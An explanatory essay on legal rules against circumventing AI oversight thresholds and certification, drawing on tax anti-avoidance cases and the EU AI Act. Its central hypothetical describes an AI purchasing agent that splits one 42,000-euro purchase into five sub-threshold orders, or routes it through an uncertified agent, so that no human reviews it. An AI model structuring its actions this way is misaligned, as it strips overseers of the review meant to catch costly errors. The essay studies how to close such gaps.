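# Rules Against Avoiding AI Oversight by Splitting Actions or Using Uncertified Intermediaries

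## How thresholds and certification rules can be avoided

A non-circumvention rule is a legal rule that applies an obligation to conduct arranged to escape it. Tax law has long had such rules, and they also exist in banking, payments, public procurement, competition and securities law. The same problem now arises in AI oversight, because many oversight rules apply only above a certain size or risk, or only to parties that hold an official approval. An operator can avoid these rules in two simple ways. Splitting means dividing one action, system or company into parts that each stay below the threshold. Routing means passing an action through another party or system so that the rule appears not to apply.

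Both methods matter more as companies hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders or changing records, with limited human involvement. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the agent was already buying and selling, and the problems came from a series of small decisions.

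### Why regulators use thresholds and certification

Nobody can review everything. A company whose software places three hundred orders a day would need a small department to read them all, and that department would spend most of its time on routine purchases such as printer paper. So regulators, and companies writing their own internal rules, set a review threshold, which is the size, risk level or other measure at which an action, system, model or company becomes subject to review.

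Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response by Institute for Law & AI staff to a draft report on AI policy in California, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) compare it to a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit, which could as well have been 66. They still defend thresholds because they think rules should be proportionate and narrow, and thresholds help make them so. They say a good threshold is easy to measure and verify, tracks the risk the policy is meant to manage, and is clear, flexible and hard to circumvent.

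Clear rules are easier to follow but also easier to circumvent. A firm that knows exactly when a rule will apply can plan either to comply or to stay just below the threshold. Vague criteria are harder to circumvent, but honest firms have to guess whether the rule applies to them. Weil and colleagues warn that an easily circumvented threshold may become useless once a few actors have shown how easy it is.

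If human review begins at 10,000 euros, an order of 9,999 euros needs no review and an order of 10,000 euros needs a full one. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. It gives a buyer with any freedom over the size of an order a reason to stay just below the threshold.

Because a regulator cannot watch every party act, certification relies on a recognised body to check the party or product in advance and then approve, license or register it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets demanding certification rules for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The main burden falls on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that before release the provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements,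 or have an outside assessor (a "notified body") do it, then declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, has lighter duties.

A provider can shorten the work by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that creates a presumption of compliance. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has been published for high-risk systems and the rest are still in development. Anyone considering certification therefore faces a large cost that is hard to predict. An uncertified party pays none of it and, unless the law reserves the activity for certified parties, can keep offering much the same service.

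### Four kinds of threshold

What an operator would have to split depends on the unit that the threshold measures.

A per-action threshold applies to each act separately, such as a payment, an order or a deleted record. It is the easiest kind to avoid, because splitting one order into two can keep each below the threshold.

A per-system threshold applies to an AI system as a whole and need not be numerical. The AI Act classes many systems as high-risk because their provider intends them for a use on a closed list, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider might try to avoid this classification by building the system as several modules, each with a harmless description, or by stating the system's purpose narrowly.

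A per-model threshold applies to the trained component on which developers build their systems. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market or society, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The weak point of this threshold is deciding which computation counts toward which model.

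A per-company threshold uses a measure such as revenue or headcount, often to exempt small firms. Weil and colleagues list small businesses among the common candidates for exemption. A firm can avoid this kind of threshold by dividing its activities among separate companies that each stay below it.

None of these levels is best for every purpose. A company threshold is simple to administer, but it can cover a large firm's harmless projects and miss a small firm's dangerous one. Weil and colleagues prefer thresholds based on computing power to developer-level thresholds, at least for now and in combination with other measures, such as tests of what a model can do. However, they are writing about the most advanced models, and oversight at one level does not automatically cover the levels below it. One company may run several models, a model may be used in dozens of systems, and a system may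 take thousands of actions in a day. Reviewing a model before its release cannot establish whether five orders later placed by a system using it were really one purchase.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company buys its equipment through an AI purchasing agent. The agent is certified for this work, and one condition of its certificate is that a human must review any order of 10,000 euros or more before it goes out. The company now needs equipment worth 42,000 euros.

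This rule is hypothetical. The AI Act does not list buying equipment as a high-risk use, so today a condition like this would more likely come from a company's own policy or a contract. But rules of this form are common, and two small changes to how the purchase is made are enough to avoid this one.

In the split purchase, the agent divides a 42,000-euro purchase into five orders of 8,400 euros each, the fewest that can all stay below the 10,000-euro review threshold. A controller who checks each order separately correctly concludes that none requires review. Every order states its true price, and the agent has hidden nothing. But because the rule applies to individual orders, the controller never compares the total with the threshold, even though the purchase as a whole needed review.

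Splitting a purchase into n orders to avoid a review benefits a company when (n − 1) × c is less than R, where c is the cost of placing one extra order and R is the cost of the review, including staff time, delay and the chance of a refusal. Having to fill in a form and chase an approval for each order deters a clerk from splitting, but for a software agent c may be close to zero, apart from extra delivery charges or a lost bulk discount. So a threshold that worked tolerably well with human buyers may work badly with agents, even if nobody has become less honest.

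An order can also be split without anyone planning it. An agent told to get the equipment by Friday could place small orders because they go through faster. Five departments that each legitimately needed 8,400 euros' worth of equipment would also leave the same five entries in the ledger.

In the routed purchase, the company's agent passes the request to another firm's uncertified agent, which places a single order for the full 42,000 euros, more than four times the threshold. This outside agent is an intermediary, meaning a person, company or AI system that stands between whoever wants an action done and the action's effect. A controller who checks each party separately finds that the company's agent has a duty but placed no order, and that the outside agent placed the order but has no duty. Both findings are again correct, and again no human reviews the purchase.

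A rule forbidding uncertified agents to place large orders would put the outside agent in breach. It would not obviously put the company in breach, even though the company wanted and received the equipment, unless another rule attributed the order to the company.

Applying a rule party by party also requires a way to identify the parties. *How to Count AIs*, an article by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, points out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often a group of running copies based on more than one model. If the company's agent starts a temporary copy of itself to place an order, it is unclear whether the certificate covers the copy or the copy counts as an outsider.

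### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that an obligation never arises, while evasion means unlawfully escaping an obligation that does apply, typically by concealment or a false statement. If the company decides that it can manage with a single machine at 8,400 euros, it avoids the review, and no one could object. If its agent places an order for 42,000 euros and records it as 8,400, that is evasion. The split purchase doesn't fit either description comfortably, because every record is true but splitting the purchase still defeats the purpose of the review.

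Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, study this middle ground for the AI Act. They call it "avoision", a term from earlier legal scholarship, and count conduct as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and makes economic sense compared with complying. They sort the possible strategies into three levels, according to how much of the Act still applies to the firm.

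A firm can try to stay outside the Act's scope altogether. Yew and colleagues cite a precedent from farming, where seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified organisms by using radiation and chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. An AI firm can similarly place a person between a system's output and the final decision, then argue that the system has no real autonomy. Yew and colleagues object that people tend to over-rely on machine advice, so adding a person may change the system's legal classification without reducing the risk.

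At the level of exemptions, the firm admits that the law covers its field but claims an exception, such as those for scientific research and open-source release in the AI Act. The precedent is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. Yew and colleagues mention that the tactic failed for defendants in US patent cases who claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue.

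A firm can accept that the Act applies but try to fall into a category with lighter obligations. It might keep a model under the computing threshold, or limit its changes to another firm's system so that it remains a deployer and does not take on a provider's duties.

The taxonomy concerns a statute about systems and models, but it applies fairly well to the purchasing agent. Splitting the purchase moves it from the category of orders that need review to the category of orders that do not. Routing the purchase moves it out of the rule's scope. If the rule had exempted urgent repairs, labelling the equipment as a repair would have moved the purchase into an exemption.

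The cost of complying with the AI Act gives firms a reason to avoid its obligations, and the fines give them a reason to stay within its wording as they do so. Yew and colleagues cite estimates from other studies that compliance could cost up to 400,000 euros for some systems and models, and could add up to 17% to development costs. These are upper estimates, not records of what any firm has paid. Fines for the most serious infringements reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

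That is an argument about incentives, and there is little evidence of how firms actually behave. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision of the AI Act was little documented in 2025, which is why they rely on examples involving whales and seeds. Little has happened since to make a proper test possible. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Firms may well be designing around those obligations already, but no authority has yet had to enforce them.

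Yew and colleagues add two reservations. First, courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and a court could rule that some of these strategies do not work, which would make them clear breaches rather than middle-ground cases. Second, loopholes may be an inherent feature of written law, and exploiting one sometimes produces useful innovation. A firm that builds a smaller, safer model to stay under a threshold has arguably served the threshold's purpose.

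### Whether any law covers single AI actions

As of December 2026, no enacted law is known to contain a non-circumvention rule written for individual AI actions, though a US state AI statute may contain one. For now, a "rule against splitting AI actions" is best understood as a type of clause that a legislature or a company could write.

The closest AI texts concern systems and models. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, cite preventing circumvention as a reason for covering providers and deployers outside the EU whose systems produce output intended for use inside it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would assess a divided system as a whole, including its agents, but to classify the system, not to decide whether five of its orders should be treated as one. Gardhouse and colleagues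 trace this focus to the Act's drafters, who wrote it before AI agents were widely used and tacitly assumed that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment and that its risks will then stay fairly stable.

Chinese authorities have come closer to regulating individual actions, though through guidelines rather than statutes. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that three government agencies issued a policy framework for AI agents in May 2026. China Policy's summary of the framework, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, lists three tiers of decisions: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Agents must not exceed their authorisation. That principle would not settle whether the split purchase is allowed, since the agent may place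 each order of 8,400 euros alone. In August 2026, China's state-backed payment association issued industry guidelines for payments by AI agents. The guidelines introduce a "know your agent" mechanism and, according to Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026), aim to reduce risks such as unauthorised transactions.

A single action by an agent can still have legal consequences under laws that are not specific to AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Maran, Gealy and Bisconti, 2026) maps particular agent actions to the legislation each one triggers, including laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Rules for transactions that someone has deliberately split come from older fields, especially tax.

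## How courts and legislatures developed anti-avoidance law

A controller who checks each of the five 8,400-euro orders separately, and finds each below the threshold, is reading the rule literally. Another controller might read the rule by its purpose, which is to have a human look at large purchases, and treat the orders as one large purchase of 42,000 euros. Tax judges have argued for about a century over whether to read rules literally or by their purpose, partly because almost any change in the form of a transaction can change the tax on it. Many of the tests that lawyers now use against splitting come from these judges' decisions.

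Two leading cases, one British and one American, came out within four months of each other in 1935. The judges in both accepted, among other things, that people are free to arrange their affairs so as to pay less tax, although lawyers often present the cases as opposites.

### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

In 1930 the Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising weekly payments to people who worked for him. One deed gave Frank Allman, a gardener with more than 27 years' service, 38 shillings a week for seven years, or until he or the Duke died if that came sooner. He would receive the money whether or not he kept working, and he could still claim full wages for any future work. But the Duke's solicitors wrote that they expected him to be content with the 38 shillings plus enough wages to bring the total up to his old pay. Allman signed, kept gardening and took home the same amount as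 before.

The arrangement saved the Duke tax because he could deduct annual payments owed under a deed, but not wages, when calculating his surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. The tax authorities argued that the 38 shillings were in substance still wages. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected the argument by four votes to one in *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935, but usually dated to 1936, the year of the printed report). Lord Tomlin wrote that every man is entitled, if he can, to order his affairs so that he owes less tax. Lord Russell thought that the state could tax people only by plain words, not because a judge believed their case fell within the spirit of a statute.

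The decision's reasoning is less formalistic than its reputation and some of its language suggest. The majority found that the deed had really changed what Allman could demand, because he would keep his 38 shillings if he left for another job. Lord Macmillan doubted that many employers would take that risk. Lord Tomlin also made an exception for shams, which are documents that merely conceal a different transaction.

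Lord Atkin dissented, but even he did not claim that the court could ignore the parties' legal rights. He thought the solicitors' letter, signed over a contract stamp, was itself a contract, under which Allman accepted the 38 shillings as part payment of his wages. One employee, Detmar Blow, had received no such letter, and in his case Lord Atkin agreed with the majority and decided for the Duke.

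### Evelyn Gregory's six-day company

Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September 1928. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33.

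US law did not tax shares that an owner received in a corporate "reorganization", which the statute defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same owner's control. The transfer in Gregory's case met that definition, so she reported only a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted her return, reasoning that Congress had written the statute in such detail that judges had little room to infer anything more.

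In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit replied that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganizations so that tax would not hinder businesses from merging, dividing or rearranging their holdings. The exemption therefore assumed that the change had some business reason, and Averill had no business. The US Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It asked whether what Gregory did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended", and found that it was not.

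Neither court held Gregory's motive against her. She would have won if she had carried out a genuine reorganization to save tax. Hand accepted that the company, Averill, and the transfers were real, but found that they did not amount to what Congress meant by a reorganization. *Gregory* is therefore a case about the meaning of a word in a statute. A court applying it to the purchasing agent would ask what "order" means in a rule intended to have humans review large purchases.

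### Ramsay and the composite transaction

By the 1970s, British advisers were selling ready-made tax schemes. Every document was genuine, so the advisers hoped the schemes would be safe under the *Westminster* decision. The customer only had to say how large a gain it wanted to cancel. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company with a taxable gain of £187,977, bought one of these schemes.

On 23 February 1973 Ramsay made two loans of £218,750 each, at 11% interest, to a company that existed for the scheme. The terms allowed Ramsay, once only, to cut the rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other to match. A week later it set one rate at zero and the other at 22%. The second loan became more valuable, and Ramsay sold it for £391,481, making a gain of £172,731 that it claimed was exempt from tax. Its shares in the borrowing company, which had cost £185,034, had lost most of their value. Ramsay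 sold them for £9,387 and claimed the loss of £175,647 as a deduction. A finance house put up the money for the loans on terms that guaranteed repayment. Apart from fees, Ramsay's financial position was unchanged, but it had a large loss on paper.

The House of Lords (1981) refused the deduction. Lord Wilberforce accepted that a court must take a genuine document as genuine, but said it need not look at the document "in blinkers", isolated from its context. If the parties intended a series of steps to operate together, a court could consider their combined effect, and the steps in *Ramsay* had together produced neither a gain nor a loss. The parties did not have to be bound to complete the series. They only expected every step to follow, and that was enough because there was no practical likelihood that they would stop halfway.

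*Gregory* depended on the meaning of the statute, while *Ramsay* depended more on how the court characterized the transaction. The five purchase orders mostly raise the *Ramsay* question, because the meaning of 10,000 euros is clear but the number of purchases is not. *Ramsay* did not overrule *Westminster*, however. Allman's deed gave him a right that outlasted his job, so a court could read the deed and the letter together and still decide for the Duke.

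In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), the House of Lords extended the *Ramsay* approach to a planned series of steps that did not cancel each other out. The Lords later made clear that a transaction does not lose its tax benefits merely because it was planned. In *Barclays Mercantile* (2004), a bank's leasing company bought a gas pipeline and leased it back to the seller in a pre-arranged and largely circular deal. The tax authorities argued that the company had not really spent money on the pipeline. The company won because the statute granted the tax allowance to whoever incurred the expenditure, and the company had done so. As Taxation (2004) reported, the Lords described *Ramsay* as an application of ordinary statutory interpretation, not a special principle of tax law. Judges still dispute when and how it applies, as members of the UK Supreme Court did in a 2025 case described in Mondaq's *RBC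 from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*.

### How US courts decide whether to combine steps

American courts have divided the same inquiry into separate tests under the step-transaction doctrine. *Step transaction doctrine*, in The Tax Adviser, quotes the US Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax result. A court may then ignore or rearrange the stops. Vasquez (2008), a lawyer in the Chief Counsel's office of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out three tests in a memorandum and treats meeting any one of them as enough for the doctrine to apply.

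Under the binding-commitment test, a court combines the steps only if the taxpayer was already bound to take the later step when taking the first. The test is easy to apply because the commitment either exists or doesn't, but courts seldom use it, and taxpayers can easily avoid it by not signing anything.

Under the end-result test, a court combines steps that were really prearranged parts of a single transaction, which the taxpayer intended from the outset to carry through to its final result. It can be hard to decide when the outset was. In the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), a financing company had bought a note in 2006 and arranged in 2007 for an investor to absorb part of any loss. In December 2011 it sold the note at a loss to a bank, which also received $24 million from the investor's account. The lower court combined the sale and the payment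 after looking at what the company intended at the end of 2011. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that the judge should first have determined when the series of steps began and then asked what the company intended at that point. The company argued that the series began in 2006 and 2007, and the government argued that it began in 2011.

Under the mutual-interdependence test, a court asks whether the legal relations created by one step would have been fruitless without the others. The test focuses more on how the steps relate to each other than on the taxpayer's plan. In the US Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners sold three parcels at a reduced price under three separate options and claimed charitable deductions. The IRS argued that the sales were interdependent. But the buyer could exercise any one option without the others, depending on how much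 money Congress provided, so the court found that the sales did not meet the test and allowed the deductions.

Vasquez's memorandum concerns purchase orders. Companies in a corporate group paid suppliers the full list price for goods and later received the group's negotiated discount as a refund. If the payment and the refund had been separate transactions, the companies could have deducted the full list price as a cost. Vasquez concluded that they were a single transaction. Everyone knew the final price on the day of the order, which satisfied the end-result test. The companies would not have paid list price without the refund, which satisfied the interdependence test. The suppliers were contractually bound to honour the discount, which appeared to satisfy the binding-commitment test too. The memorandum is the opinion of a tax authority lawyer, not a court ruling, but it shows how readily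 the tests extend from share deals to ordinary purchases.

### Economic substance

Even a single-step transaction can do nothing except reduce tax. US courts developed the economic substance doctrine to address such transactions. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) traces the doctrine back to *Gregory*. Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code as section 7701(o) in the *Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010*.

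The section sets two tests, and a transaction must pass both. Leaving aside federal income tax effects, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way (an effect test), and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it (a purpose test). Before 2010, the appeals courts disagreed about how to combine the two tests. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) describes one court's view, from 2001, that a transaction with real economic effects still failed if it had no business purpose and its motive was tax avoidance.

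The statute treats a series of transactions as a transaction, so a taxpayer cannot avoid it by dividing one scheme into parts. Its two requirements apply only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", but the section contains no test of relevance. Litigation has since focused mainly on that omission.

### Abuse of rights in EU law

The EU version began with a dispute over an export subsidy, *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2000. A German company had exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed the refund that the EU paid to exporters, but the goods then came straight back. The company had met the formal conditions for the refund, much as Gregory had met the definition of a reorganization.

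The Court set two requirements for finding an abuse. The objective element is that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved, despite formal compliance. The subjective element is an intention to obtain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. A short case report, *Emsland-Starke GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas*, explains that the scheme failed because the circular route had no commercial goal, so it could not be one of several ways to reach one.

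In *Halifax* (2006), the European Court of Justice adapted the test to value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a bank, made mostly VAT-exempt supplies and so could recover little of the VAT on building its call centres. It placed other parties and transactions between itself and the builder to recover more. The Court held that such an arrangement is abusive if it produces a tax advantage contrary to the purpose of the VAT rules and objective factors show that its essential aim was to obtain that advantage.

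A tax authority can therefore establish the "subjective" element from objective evidence, such as the links between the parties, the artificial steps and the absence of any other reason for them. It does not need a confession or an incriminating email. The requirement also protects the taxpayer, since the Court, following its Advocate General, regarded the ban on abuse as irrelevant where the activity may have some explanation other than gaining a tax advantage. *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* quotes the passage.

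According to isurv's *Halifax plc v Customs & Excise Commissioners*, a court that finds an abuse must redefine the transactions to restore the situation that would have existed without the abuse, rather than simply declare them void. Halifax would then owe the VAT it would have borne if it had dealt with the builder in the ordinary way.

### The UK's double reasonableness test

A general anti-avoidance rule is a broad provision that denies the benefit of an arrangement made mainly to defeat a law's purpose. The UK long had no such rule. In December 2010 the government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to study whether to adopt one, and his group recommended a narrow rule aimed at abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2020), the UK tax authority. Parliament enacted it in the *Finance Act 2013* as the "general anti-abuse rule".

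The first stage is easy for HMRC to satisfy, and much respectable tax planning meets it. An arrangement qualifies if it would be reasonable to conclude that obtaining a tax advantage was its main purpose or one of its main purposes.

At the second stage the arrangement must also be abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this double reasonableness because of the deliberate repetition. To find a scheme abusive, a judge must conclude both that it is unreasonable and that nobody could reasonably take the opposite view. The taxpayer therefore wins if competent and honest advisers would disagree about whether the scheme is reasonable.

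The Act lists three matters to consider here: whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A deduction far larger than the taxpayer's economic loss may indicate abuse, and Ramsay's paper loss would be a good example. Evidence that the arrangement followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time may help the taxpayer. HMRC has to prove that the arrangement was abusive and that its adjustments to the tax are just and reasonable.

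### The five purchase orders

A drafter or a court could use these doctrines as models, although none of them governs a company's rule about its purchasing agent. They can give different results when the facts change slightly. In the table, "yes" means the test is met and the orders count as one purchase of 42,000 euros.

| Facts | Binding commitment | End result | Mutual interdependence | Abuse of rights |
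|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five machines that each work alone, planned together and split only to escape review | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five parts of one production line, planned together and split because they ship from five warehouses | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five machines that each work alone, under one signed contract, ordered in stages to spread the cost | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machines bought as needs arise, under a standing instruction to keep every order below 10,000 euros | No | No | No | Possibly |
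| Five departments, each buying for itself | No | No | No | No |

Two of the three American tests would not combine the orders in a plain case of splitting. The company has not promised anyone that it will place the later orders, and each machine is useful without the others, like the parcels of land in *Klauer*. The end-result test does combine the orders, because the agent had a plan for all five machines before it placed the first order. A reviewer would need evidence of that plan, such as the original instruction to the agent.

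The production line shows the most basic difference between the tests, which is whether the reason for splitting a purchase matters. Under the end-result test, a court asks whether there was one plan, regardless of why the company split it, so the purchase needs review. Under the abuse-of-rights test the reason is decisive, and the purchase doesn't need review because shipping from different warehouses is a good reason to split it. The better answer depends on the purpose of the review. If the purpose is to prevent expensive mistakes, the purchase should be reviewed, since an innocent reason for splitting it doesn't make a 42,000-euro mistake less likely or less expensive. If the purpose is only to catch operators who game the threshold, review is unnecessary because this company wasn't trying to avoid it.

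The standing instruction produces the reverse result. When the first order is placed, nobody intends to buy 42,000 euros' worth of equipment, so there is no single transaction to reassemble. An abuse test could still apply to the practice, since an instruction to stay below the threshold is strong evidence of an aim to avoid the rule. But the reviewer would also have to show that the purchases taken together were of the kind the rule was meant to cover, which is difficult if the needs arose separately.

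Speed is an independent reason for an agent to split an order if small orders go through faster because suppliers keep small quantities in stock. It doesn't count if small orders are faster only because no human reviews them, since skipping review is the advantage that the rule denies.

### From tax to regulation

Courts have also used these ideas outside tax. *Emsland-Stärke* was about agricultural subsidies. A thesis by Bobic on abuse of rights in EU law begins with an earlier case, *Van Binsbergen* (1974), in which the Court of Justice accepted that a country may act against someone who establishes himself abroad to avoid its professional rules while directing his services mainly at that country. The Court later considered similar arguments about broadcasters. Courts have applied purposive interpretation beyond tax as well. When the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber drivers were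 "workers" with statutory rights, despite what their contracts said, it drew on the line of cases that began with *Ramsay*.

In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had formed a company in England, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The Court of Justice held that choosing the country with the more lenient company law was not in itself an abuse. A similar limit on anti-avoidance rules makes sense for thresholds. A purposive reading should cover the 42,000-euro purchase split into five pieces but not the company that makes do with a single machine, since the rule exempts small purchases.

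Avoidance is harder to undo outside tax. A tax authority can send a new bill, with interest, but nobody can hold a pre-purchase review after the purchase. Treating the five orders as one in December does not supply the human review that was missed in June. *Halifax*-style redefinition therefore works only partly for oversight, and a rule for AI actions would have to stop the later orders in a series or attach some other consequence to the missed review.

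Tax judges can also compare a paper loss with a real one. Oversight has no comparable ready measure, but one could adapt section 7701(o) by asking two questions. Apart from removing the review, did splitting the purchase change anything meaningful for the company, and did the company have a substantial reason to split it? For five orders from one supplier on one day at one price, the answer to both is no. If the payments were staggered in a way that helps the company's cash flow, the answer to both may well be yes.

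The purpose of a threshold can also be hard to state. A company may have chosen 10,000 euros only because its staff had time to review the orders above that amount. A judge can infer that the company wanted large purchases reviewed, but can infer little about whether purchases made over six months should count as one.

Courts may apply some of this reasoning to AI statutes even without an anti-avoidance clause. A court that reads the EU AI Act as Hand read the revenue statute could reject some of the strategies that Yew and colleagues describe. For example, a firm that only nominally keeps a human in the loop might satisfy the literal terms of an exclusion but still fall outside what the legislature meant it to cover.

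### A general clause and the objection from legal certainty

Legislators outside tax have often preferred specific clauses, as in US bank-reporting law and the EU's rules for large online platforms. The main argument for adding a general clause is that drafters cannot foresee every arrangement. In 1981, Ramsay's lawyers argued against a general approach, saying that Parliament had chosen to close capital gains tax loopholes one at a time and that judges should leave it to do so. Lord Wilberforce answered that avoidance techniques improve, and that if courts did not adapt, tax would be lost, Parliament would be overloaded, or most likely both. His argument applies at least as strongly to AI, since the AI Act was drafted before agents were in wide use, and its drafters could hardly have listed the ways agents might split an action.

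One objection to this is that people should be able to know the law before they act. In the *Westminster* case, Lord Tomlin borrowed the seventeenth-century jurist Edward Coke's contrast between the straight measuring rod of the law and the "crooked cord of discretion". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an American advocacy group, similarly argued in a May 2026 court brief that courts must set out clearly when the economic substance doctrine is relevant, both to give taxpayers fair notice and to preserve the separation of powers, under which Congress, not judges or officials, makes the law.

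The dispute had intensified a month earlier, when the federal Tenth Circuit appeals court decided *Liberty Global v. United States*. The 2017 US tax reform had left a gap between the start dates of two provisions. In 2018 the telecommunications group Liberty Global used the gap in a restructuring called Project Soy, which generated $2.4 billion of foreign earnings and, with them, a large deduction. According to PwC's *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global citing economic substance doctrine* (2026), the company conceded that the first three steps of the restructuring did not meaningfully change its economic position. The court voted two to one to disregard those steps and refuse a refund.

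Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) points out that the Tenth Circuit analysed the entire restructuring as a single transaction and gave no test for when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies to define the scope of a transaction carefully. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* complains of a lack of meaningful guidance. The uncertainty is real, although these firms probably dislike the decision anyway because they advise companies that might want to do something similar. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court had held that a judge must decide whether the doctrine is relevant as a separate step, before applying its two limbs. MGO, an accounting firm, notes that the Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's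 appeal. Two taxpayers with the same scheme could therefore face different tests because they live in different states.

A vague rule gives power to officials as well as judges. Hani and Tebbs, writing for tax practitioners, report that the IRS has relaxed internal safeguards that limited when its examiners could invoke section 7701(o), and has begun to use the doctrine in prominent disputes, including some in which the taxpayer was challenging the validity of the agency's regulations. A company might reasonably worry that an AI regulator would likewise use a general anti-avoidance clause against its critics.

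Still, the fair-notice complaint is weak when avoidance is clearly the purpose. Ramsay's advisers had told it in writing that the scheme was pure tax avoidance without commercial justification, so it could not claim surprise. An operator who instructs an agent to keep every order at 9,999 euros is in much the same position. The complaint has real force when a company has both commercial and avoidance reasons. It is also somewhat stronger for software, because an engineer can program a threshold of 10,000 euros far more reliably than a ban on abusive arrangements.

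One way drafters can reduce the uncertainty is to put specific rules first, using numbers and dates to cover the known forms of splitting, and keep the general clause for what those rules miss. The general clause would be no clearer, but most operators would never need to think about it.

The UK's advisory panel limits official discretion. HMRC's adjustments under the anti-abuse rule can take effect only after HMRC completes a procedure that provides for referring arrangements to the panel. A court or tribunal must then take into account any opinion the panel gave, along with any HMRC guidance the panel had approved when the taxpayer acted. The panel does not decide the case, but the opinion of outside experts is good evidence of what reasonable people could think, which is the question under the double reasonableness test. An AI regulator could similarly consult people who run procurement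 or engineering teams, since they would know which ways of dividing a project are normal.

An advance ruling lets an operator describe a plan and learn how the authority will treat it before acting. Tax authorities have been wary of giving such rulings on anti-avoidance questions. The IRS has long declined to rule in advance on whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant to a transaction, though Australia's tax office gives binding private rulings on its general anti-avoidance provision. For an agent placing three hundred orders a day, a ruling on each order would defeat the purpose of having a threshold, so rulings would have to cover types of purchase.

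### When a specific rule displaces a general one

Lawyers ordinarily presume that a specific rule prevails over a general one when they conflict. If specific rules always prevailed, a general anti-avoidance rule would be nearly useless, because avoiders almost always rely on some specific provision. The Board of Tax Appeals relied on a version of this presumption in *Gregory*, and Hand answered that courts must read a statute's words in context, however detailed the statute is.

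Some UK tax provisions are "priority rules", which give one set of rules precedence over everything else. Section 212 of the *Finance Act 2013* expressly makes even these subject to the general anti-abuse rule, so a specific provision does not displace the general rule just because it has priority over other rules. However, a taxpayer who uses a relief as Parliament intended has not behaved abusively.

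Section 7701(o) has no equivalent sentence, so its reach depends heavily on when the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explained that taxpayers may generally rely on the tax code's detailed rules when planning, but that courts can deny benefits despite literal compliance. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance would treat the doctrine as irrelevant to any choice among options that the code otherwise allows. The Tenth Circuit did not go that far. RSM's *Tenth Circuit's Liberty Global decision* reports that the court's ruling gives no blanket exemption to common steps in a merger or restructuring when they form part of a larger plan.

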